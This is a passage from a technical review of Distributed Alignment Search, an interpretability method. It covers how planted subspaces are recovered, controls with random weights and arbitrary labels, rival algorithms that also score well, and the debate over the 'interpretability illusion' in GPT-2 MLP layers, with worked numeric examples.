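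The variation also has to be independent of the planted variable. If n always equals v, the source minus the base is (2, 2), and the first coordinate after the swap is cos 2θ + sin 2θ. This is positive from −22.5 to 67.5 degrees, so a direction 60 degrees away from the planted one can get a perfect score. The coordinate is largest at 22.5 degrees, where it is 1.41, compared with 1 for the planted direction. The loss is also lowest at 22.5 degrees, so if the search had found the planted direction, more training would move it away.

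### Measuring the distance between subspaces

If we know the planted subspace, we can measure the search's error in degrees. When the planted subspace and the one DAS found are both single directions, the error is the angle between them. For larger subspaces, we need several angles, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in the planted subspace and any direction in the one DAS found. The second is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on until the smaller subspace has no directions left.

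The principal angles between the planted and found subspaces can be computed from two matrices, A and B. The columns of A are perpendicular unit vectors that span the planted subspace, and the columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the found subspace. The singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the angles. The DAS implementation in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, learns only the k perpendicular vectors that span the subspace, so B is already available when the search ends.

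*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) combines the angles into one score for comparing subspaces, the mean of the squared cosines:

alignment = ‖AᵀB‖² / N

Here ‖AᵀB‖² is the sum of the squared entries of AᵀB, and N is the dimension of the smaller subspace. The score is 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one and 0 if the two are at right angles. In the two-coordinate example, a direction at 30 degrees has perfect IIA and an alignment of 0.75.

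The score has to be compared with chance. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026), a paper on simulating people's survey answers, proves that a random subspace with r of d dimensions has an average alignment of r/d with a fixed subspace of the same size. For one direction in a layer of 16 neurons, this is about 0.06. The search with the best score in the equality table used eight of 16 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would have an average alignment of 0.5 with a planted one.

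The alignment can be misleading when the planted and recovered subspaces differ in size. If the planted variable lies along one direction and the search returns eight dimensions that include it, the alignment is 1, even though the swap also copies seven directions unrelated to the variable. The whole layer always scores 1. Reports should therefore give the dimensions of both subspaces alongside the alignment.

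The average can also hide a partial recovery. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) describes an experiment that used partial least squares, a regression method that finds directions in the data that help predict a label, to look for planted subspaces. In the strongest setting, the cosine of the first principal angle was between 0.86 and 0.98, but the cosine of the second was only about 0.02 to 0.12. The method found one planted direction and missed the others, because a single numerical label in a linear model identifies only one combined direction.

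DAS can face a similar limit in the hand-set equality network, where a single direction is as correct an answer as all four left-equality neurons. A fair comparison therefore has to use the directions that later layers read, rather than all the neurons where the variable was planted.

If nobody knows the true subspace, we can still compare two runs of the same search. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* reports a second random start of its search for a single direction in a number-comparison task. With two-digit numbers, the two directions had a cosine of 0.99, and both had an IIA of 0.94 on new examples. With three-digit numbers, the cosine was 0.82, an angle of about 35 degrees, and the IIAs were 0.86 and 0.80, so two quite different directions had similar scores. Agreement between runs is encouraging but doesn't prove that the direction is right, since both runs could find the same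 wrong one, as they would in the example where n always equals v. The study also found that a direction learned at another site partly encoded the result of the comparison rather than the number it was meant to represent.

### Recovering variables without naming them first

Principal angles don't depend on how a method divides a subspace into individual axes. This suits DAS, because rotating the axes inside a variable's block doesn't change the swap. Other methods try to recover each axis. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (2026) measures subspace recovery and axis recovery separately, and several of the methods it compares recover the right subspace but not the right ordered axes.

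Axes matter most when nobody has proposed an algorithm beforehand. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the high-level variables from measurements of a system alone. They generated artificial systems of 16 to 128 measured variables in which 3 to 8 hidden factors carry all the influence, and matched each learned factor with a true one. The average correlation was 0.83 across 13 settings in which a perfect match was possible in theory.

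As a control, the researchers also rotated the true factors at random, which keeps the subspace but mixes the axes, and scored the result against the originals. In systems with 64 variables, 6 factors, a layered structure and no noise, the learned factors scored 0.93 and the rotated ones 0.69. With 16 variables and 3 factors, the scores were 0.80 and 0.70, and the learned score varied by 0.16 between systems, so the advantage is much less certain. The conditions were also favourable, because the method was given the number of factors, and every factor had at least one measured variable that influenced no other factor and one that no other factor influenced.

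Saulus and colleagues then applied the method to five small networks they had trained to decide whether a number is divisible by 6. The obvious approach is to check divisibility by 2 and by 3. The method learned three factors from the 96 hidden neurons. On a measure that also detects non-linear relationships, the factors scored 0.72 for the expected concepts and 0.07 for irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 7. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2, but the match for divisibility by 3 was much weaker, at 0.32 on the non-linear measure. The researchers note that a weak match may mean that the network solves the task another way, perhaps with a shortcut that works only up to one million, the largest number in its training range. Because nobody planted divisibility by 3, the experiment can't show whether the network lacks that variable or the method missed it.

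## Controls with nothing to find, and rival algorithms that also pass

Researchers have tested DAS for false positives by running it on networks with random weights and on trained networks with labels that match nothing the network computes. They have also scored algorithms other than the one they favoured. All the searches in this section use linear maps.

### Untrained networks of growing width

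Geiger and colleagues ran the equality search on networks with random weights and a 16-dimensional input. IIA stayed near 50% in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was much wider than the input. It reached 64% when the hidden layer was 256 times as wide as the input, according to *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* (2026), an unreviewed blog post by the GitHub user shengweiming. With 16 inputs, that is 4,096 neurons.

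The likely reason is that a wide random layer computes thousands of functions of the same 16 numbers. Each neuron takes a random mixture of the inputs and sets negative results to zero. A weighted sum of enough such neurons can approximate many non-linear functions, including whether two objects match. The search only has to find directions that correlate with left equality and affect the output.

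This control supports the scores in the equality table, because those networks had only 16 or 32 neurons per layer. It is less reassuring for large models, because the Alpaca layers that Wu and colleagues searched are also 4,096 wide. However, text varies in far more than 16 ways, and a layer's width relative to the input may matter more than the width itself.

### Arbitrary answers in language models

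Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) used a different control in *CausalGym*, a set of 29 tasks about English grammar. In this control, the network is trained but the answers are arbitrary. In one task, the base is "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and the source is "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". Swapping the right direction should make the model prefer "are". The researchers tested Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same text. For each task, layer and position, they used DAS to learn a single direction from 400 examples and scored it on 100 others.

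Their score is a log odds-ratio instead of IIA:

log [ p(is) / p(are) before the swap × p(are) / p(is) after the swap ]

If "is" has a probability of 0.6 and "are" 0.1, and the swap exchanges these probabilities, the score is ln(6 × 6) ≈ 3.6. A swap with no effect scores 0. A swap can score well without changing which word is more likely. If it moves "is" to 0.4 and "are" to 0.3, the score is about 1.5, but IIA would count the swap as a failure.

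For the control, Arora and colleagues replaced the two answers with "dog" and "give". In a task about gender, for instance, every "he" became "dog" and every "she" became "give". The inputs still fall into the same two groups, so there is a consistent rule to learn, but there is no reason to expect the model to connect a person's gender with these words. The idea comes from control tasks that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 for probes, which are classifiers trained to read information from activations.

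Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control. Arora and colleagues compute it at each position, take the highest value in each layer, and average over layers and tasks. They do the same for the score on the real task. Subtracting the average selectivity from the average real score therefore gives a minimum for the control score, since the best position may differ between the two:

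| Pythia model | DAS on the real tasks | Selectivity | Control score, at least | Control as a share of the real score, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 3.94 | 1.84 | 2.10 | 53% |
| 160 million | 7.93 | 2.93 | 5.00 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.34 | 7.40 | 69% |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 2.48 | 7.47 | 75% |

In the largest of these models, DAS's effect on an arbitrary pair of words is at least three quarters of its effect on real grammar. Linear probes, which are trained without the model's outputs, have much smaller effects there but higher selectivity. Arora and colleagues conclude that access to the outputs during training gives DAS much of its advantage.

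The model distinguishes "author" from "authors", and the activations at the site differ accordingly in both versions of the task, so the control doesn't show that the grammatical variables are absent. But the model has no link from that difference to "dog" and "give", so the control measures how well the search can create one. A high raw score shows that the activations contain the distinction and that changing them along some direction can produce the desired answer, but not that the model normally uses that direction.

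Arora and colleagues also found an effect in a newly initialised Pythia model. They report that Wu and colleagues had earlier found substantial effects with a variant of DAS, both in a randomly initialised model and with irrelevant answers.

### Random weights and shuffled labels in BERT

The 2026 blog post reports the opposite result for BERT. Geiger and colleagues had not run a random-weight control on their BERT entailment model. Each input is a pair of sentences that differ in one word, such as "car" and "taxi", and may contain a "not". The algorithm has one variable for negation and one for the relation between the two words, and it reverses the relation if there is a negation.

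The blogger first repeated the original experiment in layer 9, with 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable. The three runs gave an IIA of 0.892, 0.872 and 0.952, compared with the original 1.00. The post uses the best run as its baseline:

| Network | Labels | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | From the algorithm | 0.952 |
| Random weights, 64 dimensions per variable | From the algorithm | 0.360 |
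| Random weights, 128 dimensions | From the algorithm | 0.385 |
| Random weights, 256 dimensions | From the algorithm | 0.393 |
| Trained | Shuffled | 0.507 |
| Trained | From two random variables | 0.503 |

The low scores with shuffled labels are weak evidence that the search cannot fit arbitrary labels. Shuffling leaves no rule connecting a pair of sentences to its label, so even a search that could fit anything would score about 0.50 on new pairs. Shuffled labels can only be used to test whether the search memorises its training pairs. The training loss ended at 77 for the correct labels, 680 for the shuffled ones and 2,373 for the random variables, so the rotation did not memorise the 24,000 training pairs to any great extent. CausalGym's control is harder to pass because "dog" and "give" follow a rule that also holds for new sentences.

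The scores for random weights are well below 0.50, which is what guessing would achieve. The post's "IIA" is an F1 score averaged over the two answers, which would explain the low scores. If the answers are equally common and a network always gives the same one, its accuracy is 0.50, but its F1 is 0.667 for that answer and 0 for the other, for an average of 0.333. The post's F1 for random BERT on the ordinary task is exactly 0.333, and most of its IIA values for fully or mostly random networks are close to that. The random network therefore appears to give one answer whatever the input, and still to do so after most swaps. The blogger instead takes the low scores as firm evidence that DAS finds nothing in a random network.

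### Networks whose output hardly moves

If a network always gives the same answer, DAS may be unable to get a high score on it, however flexible the search is. A swap changes the base activation u to u + P(v − u), where v is the source activation and P is an orthogonal projection. Such a projection never makes a vector longer, so the swap moves the activation by at most the distance between u and v. Suppose the output depends on whether a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold, and the weight vector has length 1. If the sum is always at least 0.5 above the threshold and no two inputs produce activations more than 0.2 apart, no swap can change the answer, whichever directions it uses. Every rotation then gets the same IIA, so the control doesn't test whether DAS would find a nonexistent variable in a network with a more responsive output.

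The difference in measures may also explain why the BERT and Pythia results differ. The log odds-ratio changes even when the relative probability of two words shifts slightly and the model's preferred word stays the same, while IIA changes only if the model's answer does. A random network could therefore show an effect on the log odds-ratio but none on IIA.

The blogger's other experiment tests some models between the two extremes. It starts with the trained BERT model and replaces its weights with random ones from the top down, beginning with the classifier that turns the last layer into an answer. BERT's layers are numbered 0 to 11, and the swap is in layer 9.

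| Parts with random weights | F1 on the ordinary task | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| Classifier and layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| Classifier and layers 10–11 | 0.333 | 0.699 |
| Classifier and layers 9–11 | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| Classifier and layers 8–11 | 0.333 | 0.517 |
| Classifier and layers 7–11 | 0.333 | 0.350 |

As more layers become random, the score stays between 0.33 and 0.42. The blogger concludes that DAS depends on what the network has learned, both at the site and in the layers that read from it. The drop in score when either part becomes random supports this.

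In the rows with an IIA of about 0.7, layers 10 and 11 and the classifier are random, so everything after the swap is untrained. The network can't do the task, and its F1 is what a constant answer would get. Yet DAS found a rotation that produced the algorithm's answer far more often than chance. Layer 9 was still trained, so its activations contained information about the sentences, and the search apparently found directions that carried some of this information through the random layers to the output. The algorithm doesn't describe this network, because the network fails on ordinary inputs. The IIA of 0.7 is therefore partly a false positive, which a control using a fully random network would not have exposed.

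These results come from one model and one task, with three runs for the baseline and one reported score for each control. They make it unlikely that a rotation can be made to fit anything in BERT. They don't show how high DAS can score in a network that responds strongly to its inputs but lacks the variable.

### Two algorithms in one layer

In a network that does solve the task, the search may also err by giving a high score to an algorithm that has the right outputs but the wrong intermediate variables.

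Consider a network for "p and q" whose hidden layer holds p in one neuron and q in the other, and whose output is True if they add up to more than 1.5. One algorithm keeps p and q separate at this point and combines them afterwards. Its variable p lies along the first neuron, where swaps give the right answer for all 16 ordered pairs of inputs. A rival algorithm has already combined them, so that the hidden layer holds the single variable "p and q". We can test the rival with a swap along the diagonal between the two neurons:

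1. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The rival's variable is True on the source, so it predicts True.
2. The source minus the base is (1, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5).
3. Adding this to the base gives (0.5, 1.5). The sum is 2, and the output is True.

This also works for all 16 pairs, because a swap along the diagonal copies the source's sum and the output depends only on that sum. Both algorithms have an IIA of 100% in the same layer, although only one of them implies that the network has already combined p and q there.

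Geiger and colleagues tested three algorithms on BERT. These are their scores with 256 dimensions per variable, each the best of three runs on the training pairs:

| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and the relation between the two words | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Relation between the two words | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identity of one word | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

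In layer 9, all three score at least 0.96. This fits the earlier finding that the subspace for the relation holds the identities of the two words. Copying both words from the source also copies their relation, so an algorithm that has already computed the relation passes too. On the equality networks, by contrast, the rival that carries the first object forward clearly failed. Whether a rival passes depends on the network and the task, so each case has to be tested.

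### Counting the algorithms that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) set out to count the rival algorithms in networks small enough to search completely. They call the approach behind DAS "what-then-where" because a researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for where it runs in the network. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

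XOR can be computed in many ways. One can check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. One can also check for "A but not B" and for "B but not A", and accept either. The search for such algorithms works as follows:

1. List the formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and NOT and are at most three steps deep. There are 56, not counting versions that only change the order of the inputs to a gate.
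2. For each formula, try the possible ways of assigning its intermediate gates to groups of neurons, and of deciding which activations count as 0 and which as 1.
3. Compute the IIA of each assignment, called a mapping, and keep those that score 100%.
4. Remove mappings that are just narrower versions of others.

In the first network, Méloux and colleagues tested only two formulas, and both passed, with 159 perfect mappings between them. In another network of the same size, they tested all 56 formulas, and four passed.

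They repeated the experiment with many networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. Among networks with at least one perfect mapping, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 in the smallest networks to 3,700 in the largest. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Adding noise to the training inputs did not significantly change these counts. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced them, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network then has fewer neurons to spare.

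The opposite approach, "where-then-what", had the same problem. It first looks for a part of the network that can do the task alone and then interprets that part. The first XOR network had 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

The same problem applies to DAS, although Méloux and colleagues didn't run DAS and assigned variables to groups of neurons instead of rotated directions. Swapping a group of neurons is the special case of DAS in which the rotation only reorders neurons, so any perfect assignment of variables to separate groups is also available to DAS. Allowing other rotations can only add solutions.

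A better objection is that XOR is too easy a test. Apart from the noise, it has only four distinct inputs, so there are few swaps on which a wrong algorithm could fail. A task such as hierarchical equality offers many more. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are far from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should explain why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, although that result concerns the where-then-what approach.

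Whether rival algorithms matter depends on what the explanation is for. If someone only wants to predict or control the output, any algorithm with a perfect score may do. But someone testing DAS on a planted variable wants to know whether the search can tell the planted algorithm from others. IIT pushes the planted algorithm's IIA towards 100% but does nothing to lower its rivals' scores, so finding the planted algorithm doesn't rule them out. InterpBench's models may be especially likely to have such rivals, since each performs only one task, and single-task networks had the most perfect mappings in the XOR experiments. Choosing the simplest candidate doesn't reliably identify the right one, because the network may use an algorithm with one extra gate.

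### A full set of controls

A convincing test of DAS on a planted network needs controls with random weights, with wrong labels and with plausible but wrong algorithms.

The search on random weights should use the same site, intervention size and number of restarts as the main search. If the main result is the best of three runs, the control should be too. The researcher should also report how often a swap changes the output at all, because a control whose output never changes can't fail. Randomising only the layers after the site is a harder check, as the BERT results show.

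Wrong labels can be shuffled or assigned by a consistent rule, as in CausalGym. Shuffled labels test memorisation, so the score on the training pairs matters. Labels assigned by a rule test whether the search can connect a real distinction to an unrelated answer, so the score on new pairs matters.

Researchers lack plausible but wrong algorithms more often than any other control. The BERT checks tested only obviously wrong ones, which is an acknowledged limitation. A good rival gives the same output as the planted algorithm on every ordinary input but has different intermediate variables. With IIT, one could plant the two equality variables in one network and the identity of the first object in another, then search both networks for both algorithms. Both networks would solve the task and respond to their inputs, which avoids the main weakness of random weights. If an algorithm scored high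 in the network where nobody planted it, the researcher would still have to check whether that network had learned it anyway.

All these comparisons also need error bars. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that a score such as IIA is an estimate from a sample of interventions and depends on how they are chosen. The control and the main search should therefore draw their pairs in the same way. For n independent pairs chosen in advance, a 95% confidence interval extends at most

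√( ln 40 / 2n )

on either side of the measured score. With 1,920 test pairs, the number Geiger and colleagues generated for the two-variable BERT algorithm, this is 0.031. The interval covers only the choice of pairs. The three BERT baseline runs differed by up to 0.08, so a researcher who relied on one run could mistake a difference between random starts for a difference between algorithms.

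## Dormant pathways: the interpretability illusion and the reply to it

The copy network in the first section has an IIA of 100% along a direction it doesn't normally use to compute its output. Swapping along that direction still makes the network behave as if a variable had changed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda, whose paper *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) is the source of the network, call this an interpretability illusion and argue that searches such as DAS can also find such directions in language models.

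### Two directions that do nothing alone

The illusion combines two directions in activation space. A disconnected direction varies with the input, but no later part of the network reads it, so changing the activation along it never affects the output. A dormant direction can affect the output, but its value is nearly the same for every input, so copying it from another input changes almost nothing. If both have length 1 and are at right angles, the illusory direction is

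v = (disconnected + dormant) / √2

Suppose a site has only these two coordinates, and the network carries a True-or-False variable past the site by another route. That route contributes 0.5 to a total when the variable is True and −0.5 when it is False. The network adds the dormant coordinate to the total and outputs True if the result is above zero. The disconnected coordinate is 1 when the variable is True and −1 when it is False, and the dormant coordinate is always 0. With a False base and a True source, a swap along v works as follows:

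1. The source minus the base is (2, 0).
2. The component of this difference along v is 2/√2 = √2.
3. The swap adds √2 times v, which is (1, 1), to the base activation (−1, 0). The new activation is (0, 1).
4. The total is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the output turns True.

Copying either coordinate alone, or both together, leaves the output unchanged:

| Coordinates copied from the source | Disconnected | Dormant | Total | Output |
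|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | False |
| Disconnected only | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | False |
| Dormant only | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | False |
| Both (the whole state) | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | False |
| The component along v | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | True |

With a True base and a False source, the dormant coordinate becomes −1 and the output correctly turns False. If the inputs agree, the output correctly stays the same. The swap along v therefore has an IIA of 100% at a site the network doesn't use.

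Makelov and colleagues prove that the patch has the largest effect when its direction combines the disconnected and dormant directions equally. In the example, swapping along a direction at an angle α to the disconnected direction moves the dormant coordinate by 2 cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees.

The same site can also be described using two directions, v and (disconnected − dormant)/√2. The variable changes the activation equally along both, and their effects on the output cancel because they push the dormant coordinate in opposite ways. Swapping only one of them stops the effects from cancelling. Under this description, the site contains two copies of the variable that normally cancel out. The two sides disagree about whether that is a discovery or an illusion.

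### Why MLP layers are prone to the illusion

An MLP expands its input into a longer vector of hidden activations, then multiplies this vector by a matrix, the down-projection, to return to the width of the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, the down-projection turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations, three quarters of the total, have no effect on the MLP's output. These dimensions form the matrix's null space, and every direction in it is disconnected.

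Suppose one layer writes a variable into the residual stream, a later layer reads it, and an MLP between them takes no part in the task. The MLP still receives the variable as part of its input, so its hidden activations vary with it. Some of this variation falls in the down-projection's null space, which provides the disconnected direction. The down-projection can produce any vector in the residual stream, so some hidden direction writes exactly what the later layer reads. That direction is dormant if the MLP doesn't normally use it for the task.

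The non-linear step inside the MLP could scramble the variable before it reaches the null space. To check this, Makelov and colleagues used ordinary web text to compare inner products between activation differences before the step with the same products after it, within the null space. The relationship was close to linear (r² of about 0.8 or more) in every layer except the first, so inputs that are easy to separate before the step should remain roughly separable after it. They therefore expect an illusory direction in nearly every MLP that lies between the component that writes a variable and the component that reads it.

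### A direction in GPT-2 that seems to carry name order

The main example is the indirect object task, in which GPT-2 Small must complete a sentence about two people with the name that has appeared only once. Earlier researchers had found four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that output a signal indicating whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups and seemed to contribute very little.

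Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name order in the hidden activations of that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Each base and source differed only in the order of the names, so a successful swap should always make the model give the wrong name. A swap with no effect therefore scores about 0% here, not 50%. They also measured how much each swap reduced the logit difference, which is the log odds of the right name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name's logit is higher on average.

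| Activations copied | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part outside the null space | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its part in the null space | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part read by the name-copying heads | 127.5% | 63.1% |
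| Its remaining part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The typical logit difference is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. A reduction of 46.7% would leave odds of about 6.5 to 1, so the MLP direction substantially affects the model's confidence, although it rarely changes the answer. Most of the effect disappears without the part of the direction in the null space, which can't influence the output on its own. Copying the whole MLP makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction's two parts have lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mix that the theory predicts.

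A single direction might be too small to capture how the MLP represents name order, so the researchers also searched for 100-dimensional subspaces. In the MLP, swapping the subspace reduced the logit difference by 62% and flipped 13% of answers. They then split each of the 100 directions into its null-space part and the rest, and swapped the space spanned by all the parts. This stops variation in the null space from leaking into the dormant directions. The reduction fell to 17%, and only 2% of answers flipped. In the residual stream, the same treatment hardly changed the reduction (190% before and 200% after).

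The MLP could still play a role that earlier research had missed. To test this, the researchers gave a copy of the MLP random weights, scaled to produce outputs of the usual size. They searched for a direction in the random copy and added the change it produced to the real MLP's output. This swap reduced the logit difference more than the direction in the trained MLP did. This is the strongest evidence in the paper. Random weights can't contain a learned mechanism for name order, so the effect depends on where the MLP is in the network rather than on what it has learned.

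### Checks on the residual-stream direction

Makelov and colleagues accept the residual-stream direction as a faithful representation of name order only after further checks, but they don't reject DAS itself.

The first check compares the direction from DAS with one calculated without DAS, which is the change to the residual stream that would most strongly shift the attention of three name-copying heads from one name to the other. The cosine between the two directions was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Swapping along the calculated direction flipped 45.1% of answers.

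They also wanted to repeat the null-space test, but every direction in the residual stream can affect some later layer. They instead used the 192 dimensions that the three heads read. The DAS direction has 91% of its length in those dimensions, while a random direction would have about half. Removing the part outside them reduced the share of flipped answers only from 74.8% to 63.1%.

Finally, they looked at which components write to the direction. Only the four heads known to carry name order wrote different values for the two orders. The MLP in layer 8 normally wrote the same values for both, but swapping along the illusory MLP direction made it write different ones.

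The residual stream is also a safer place to search because it is a bottleneck. Every component adds its output for a token to the same stream, so the variable cannot bypass the site at that token. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching there and checking a direction's role by means other than its effect on the output.

### Editing a fact that a layer doesn't store

The second example uses GPT-2 XL, a larger model, which completes factual sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". For each of 40 pairs of facts from eight relations, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction in an MLP along which swapping activations would make the model give the other fact's answer, such as "Rome". The swaps often succeeded. Removing the null-space part of the direction destroyed the effect, and copying the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

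These swaps are closely related to rank-one editing, a way to change a fact permanently by adding a simple matrix to the down-projection W. The edited matrix is W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. Let u be the MLP activation on the base and u′ the one on the source. A swap along v adds

((u′ − u) · v) W v

to the MLP's output. An edit adds a(b · u). If a is the vector above and b · u = 1, the edit and the swap produce the same output on the base.

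At the two-coordinate site, W is (0, 1) because the network reads only the dormant coordinate. The swap adds 1, so a = 1, and b = (−1, 0) satisfies the condition for the base activation (−1, 0). The edited weights are (−1, 1). This connects the previously disconnected coordinate and changes the site's contribution on the base from 0 to 1. Unlike a swap, the edit applies to all inputs, so the source's contribution also changes, from 0 to −1. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers found a negligible difference between a one-off swap and the matching permanent edit for the fact in question.

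They also worked in the other direction, starting from edits made by ROME, a well-known model-editing method. In layers 20 to 35, an intervention along a single direction closely reproduced the edits. Without its null-space part, the intervention scored below 0.001, where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer.

This would explain the earlier finding that ROME can change a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it. It is acceptable for an edit to create a new pathway, since its purpose is to change the model, but a successful edit doesn't show that the layer contained the fact.

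### The reply from the developers of DAS

All five researchers who wrote the original DAS paper also co-wrote *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). The reply accepts that swaps can have such effects but rejects the word "illusion". It treats these effects as facts about distributed representations that an interpretability method should be able to find.

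Their main argument is that the null-space test also rejects good explanations. In the copy network, the hidden activation is (x, 0, x) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). Both sides regard the third neuron as the right place for x. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part in the null space, (0, −0.4, 0.8). With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping along the third neuron gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that using only the part that affects the output gives 1.8, a change of 0.8 instead of 4. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test would classify the right direction as illusory.

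But the 20% figure depends on the vector's length. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.447, and the swap formula uses the vector twice, first to measure the difference between the inputs and then to apply it, so the effect is multiplied by 0.447² = 0.2. Makelov and colleagues rescale the vector to length 1, as a proper swap requires. The new activation is then (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the full effect remains. Rescaling therefore removes the apparent illusion in this network, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that it would make the illusion even larger.

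The test still fails on the copy network, but for a different reason, which is that the illusory direction, halfway between the first and second neurons, also passes. Because the network has only one output, the part of any direction that affects the output lies along (0, 2, 1). After rescaling, the right direction and the illusory one therefore produce the same swap and keep their full effect. The test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, where the part outside the null space can vary in 768 dimensions.

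Wu and colleagues also make a more general geometric point that doesn't depend on the 20%. Activations vary with the inputs, and nothing in training forces this variation to avoid the null space of the next layer. A direction that describes the variation well may therefore have a large null-space part. In the copy network, for example, activations vary along (1, 0, 1), which includes the disconnected first neuron.

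In an appendix, they add that several descriptions of one network can be correct at once. If we rotate the first two coordinates of the copy network by 45 degrees, the three coordinates contribute x, −x and x to the output. The first coordinate is now the illusory direction. Replacing its x with x′ gives an output of x′ − x + x = x′, and replacing the third coordinate's x gives the same output. On this view, the network holds more than one copy of x, and DAS has found one of them.

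Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial in the copy network, because a suitable rotation of the hidden layer makes the illusory direction the only one that both varies and affects the output. They consider the cancelling-copies description unlikely in a language model because it would require nearly every MLP between a writer and a reader, even one with random weights, to contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly. A rotation that made the MLP direction look natural would also have to mix the activations of separate components, which seem to do different jobs. The reply doesn't discuss the random-weight experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that DAS has found something the MLP learned.

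### How much the experiments depend on their set-up

Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from language models. They repeated the name-order search and got nearly the same scores, with an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They interpret 4% as a failure to find a variable, since DAS had reached about 85% on Alpaca even in demanding tests. By that standard, the MLP result would not have misled anyone.

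The disagreement is therefore partly about which measure to use. A swap can greatly reduce the logit difference without changing the answer. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the answer stays the same. This example doesn't describe GPT-2, whose odds start at about 33 to 1. Makelov and colleagues reply to the general concern by pointing out that circuits usually spread a signal over several components, so three components with an effect of this size could together change the answer. The choice of measure still matters for DAS, because it trains on probabilities and can settle on a direction that shifts them without changing many answers.

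The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The matching high-level causal model is trivial because it always returns the source's answer. Many directions could satisfy it, and a direction fitted to one pair will probably not work for others. Wu and colleagues say that DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples. This criticism doesn't apply to the name-order experiment, where the test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording.

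The reply also reports evidence that DAS can find the right location. In the residual stream, IIA for name order rose from about 11% at the start of layer 8 to 69% at the end. The output of that layer's attention block scored 48%, while the MLP's input and output scored 0%. Leaving out attention heads 6 and 10, the two in that layer that earlier researchers had identified, reduced the score most. But those two heads together scored below 20%, and single heads scored 0%, so the signal seems to be more widely spread than the earlier account suggested.

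### Which direction the optimiser prefers

Neither example from GPT-2 has a known answer, so neither can show what the search does when the right direction competes with an illusory one. A small network with a planted variable can. Suppose the activation has three coordinates:

- The planted coordinate is 1 when the variable is True and −1 when it is False. The output reads it with weight 1.
- The disconnected coordinate is g or −g, with the same sign as the planted one. The output doesn't read it.
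- The dormant coordinate is always 0. The output reads it with weight g.

The network outputs True if the weighted total is above zero. The total is 1 on True inputs and −1 on False ones. With a False base and a True source, the activations differ by (2, 2g, 0), and the output weights are (1, 0, g). A swap along a direction w of length 1 changes the total by

((2, 2g, 0) · w) × ((1, 0, g) · w)

The first factor measures how much the inputs differ along w, and the second how strongly the output reads w. The product is largest when w lies halfway between the two vectors, which is along (2, g, g). Since the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the total rises, this is the direction that DAS moves towards:

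| g | Total after a swap along the planted direction | Along the illusory direction | Along the best direction for the loss | Angle between the best and planted directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0° |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.75 | 1.25 | 19° |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 35° |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 55° |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 17 | 71° |

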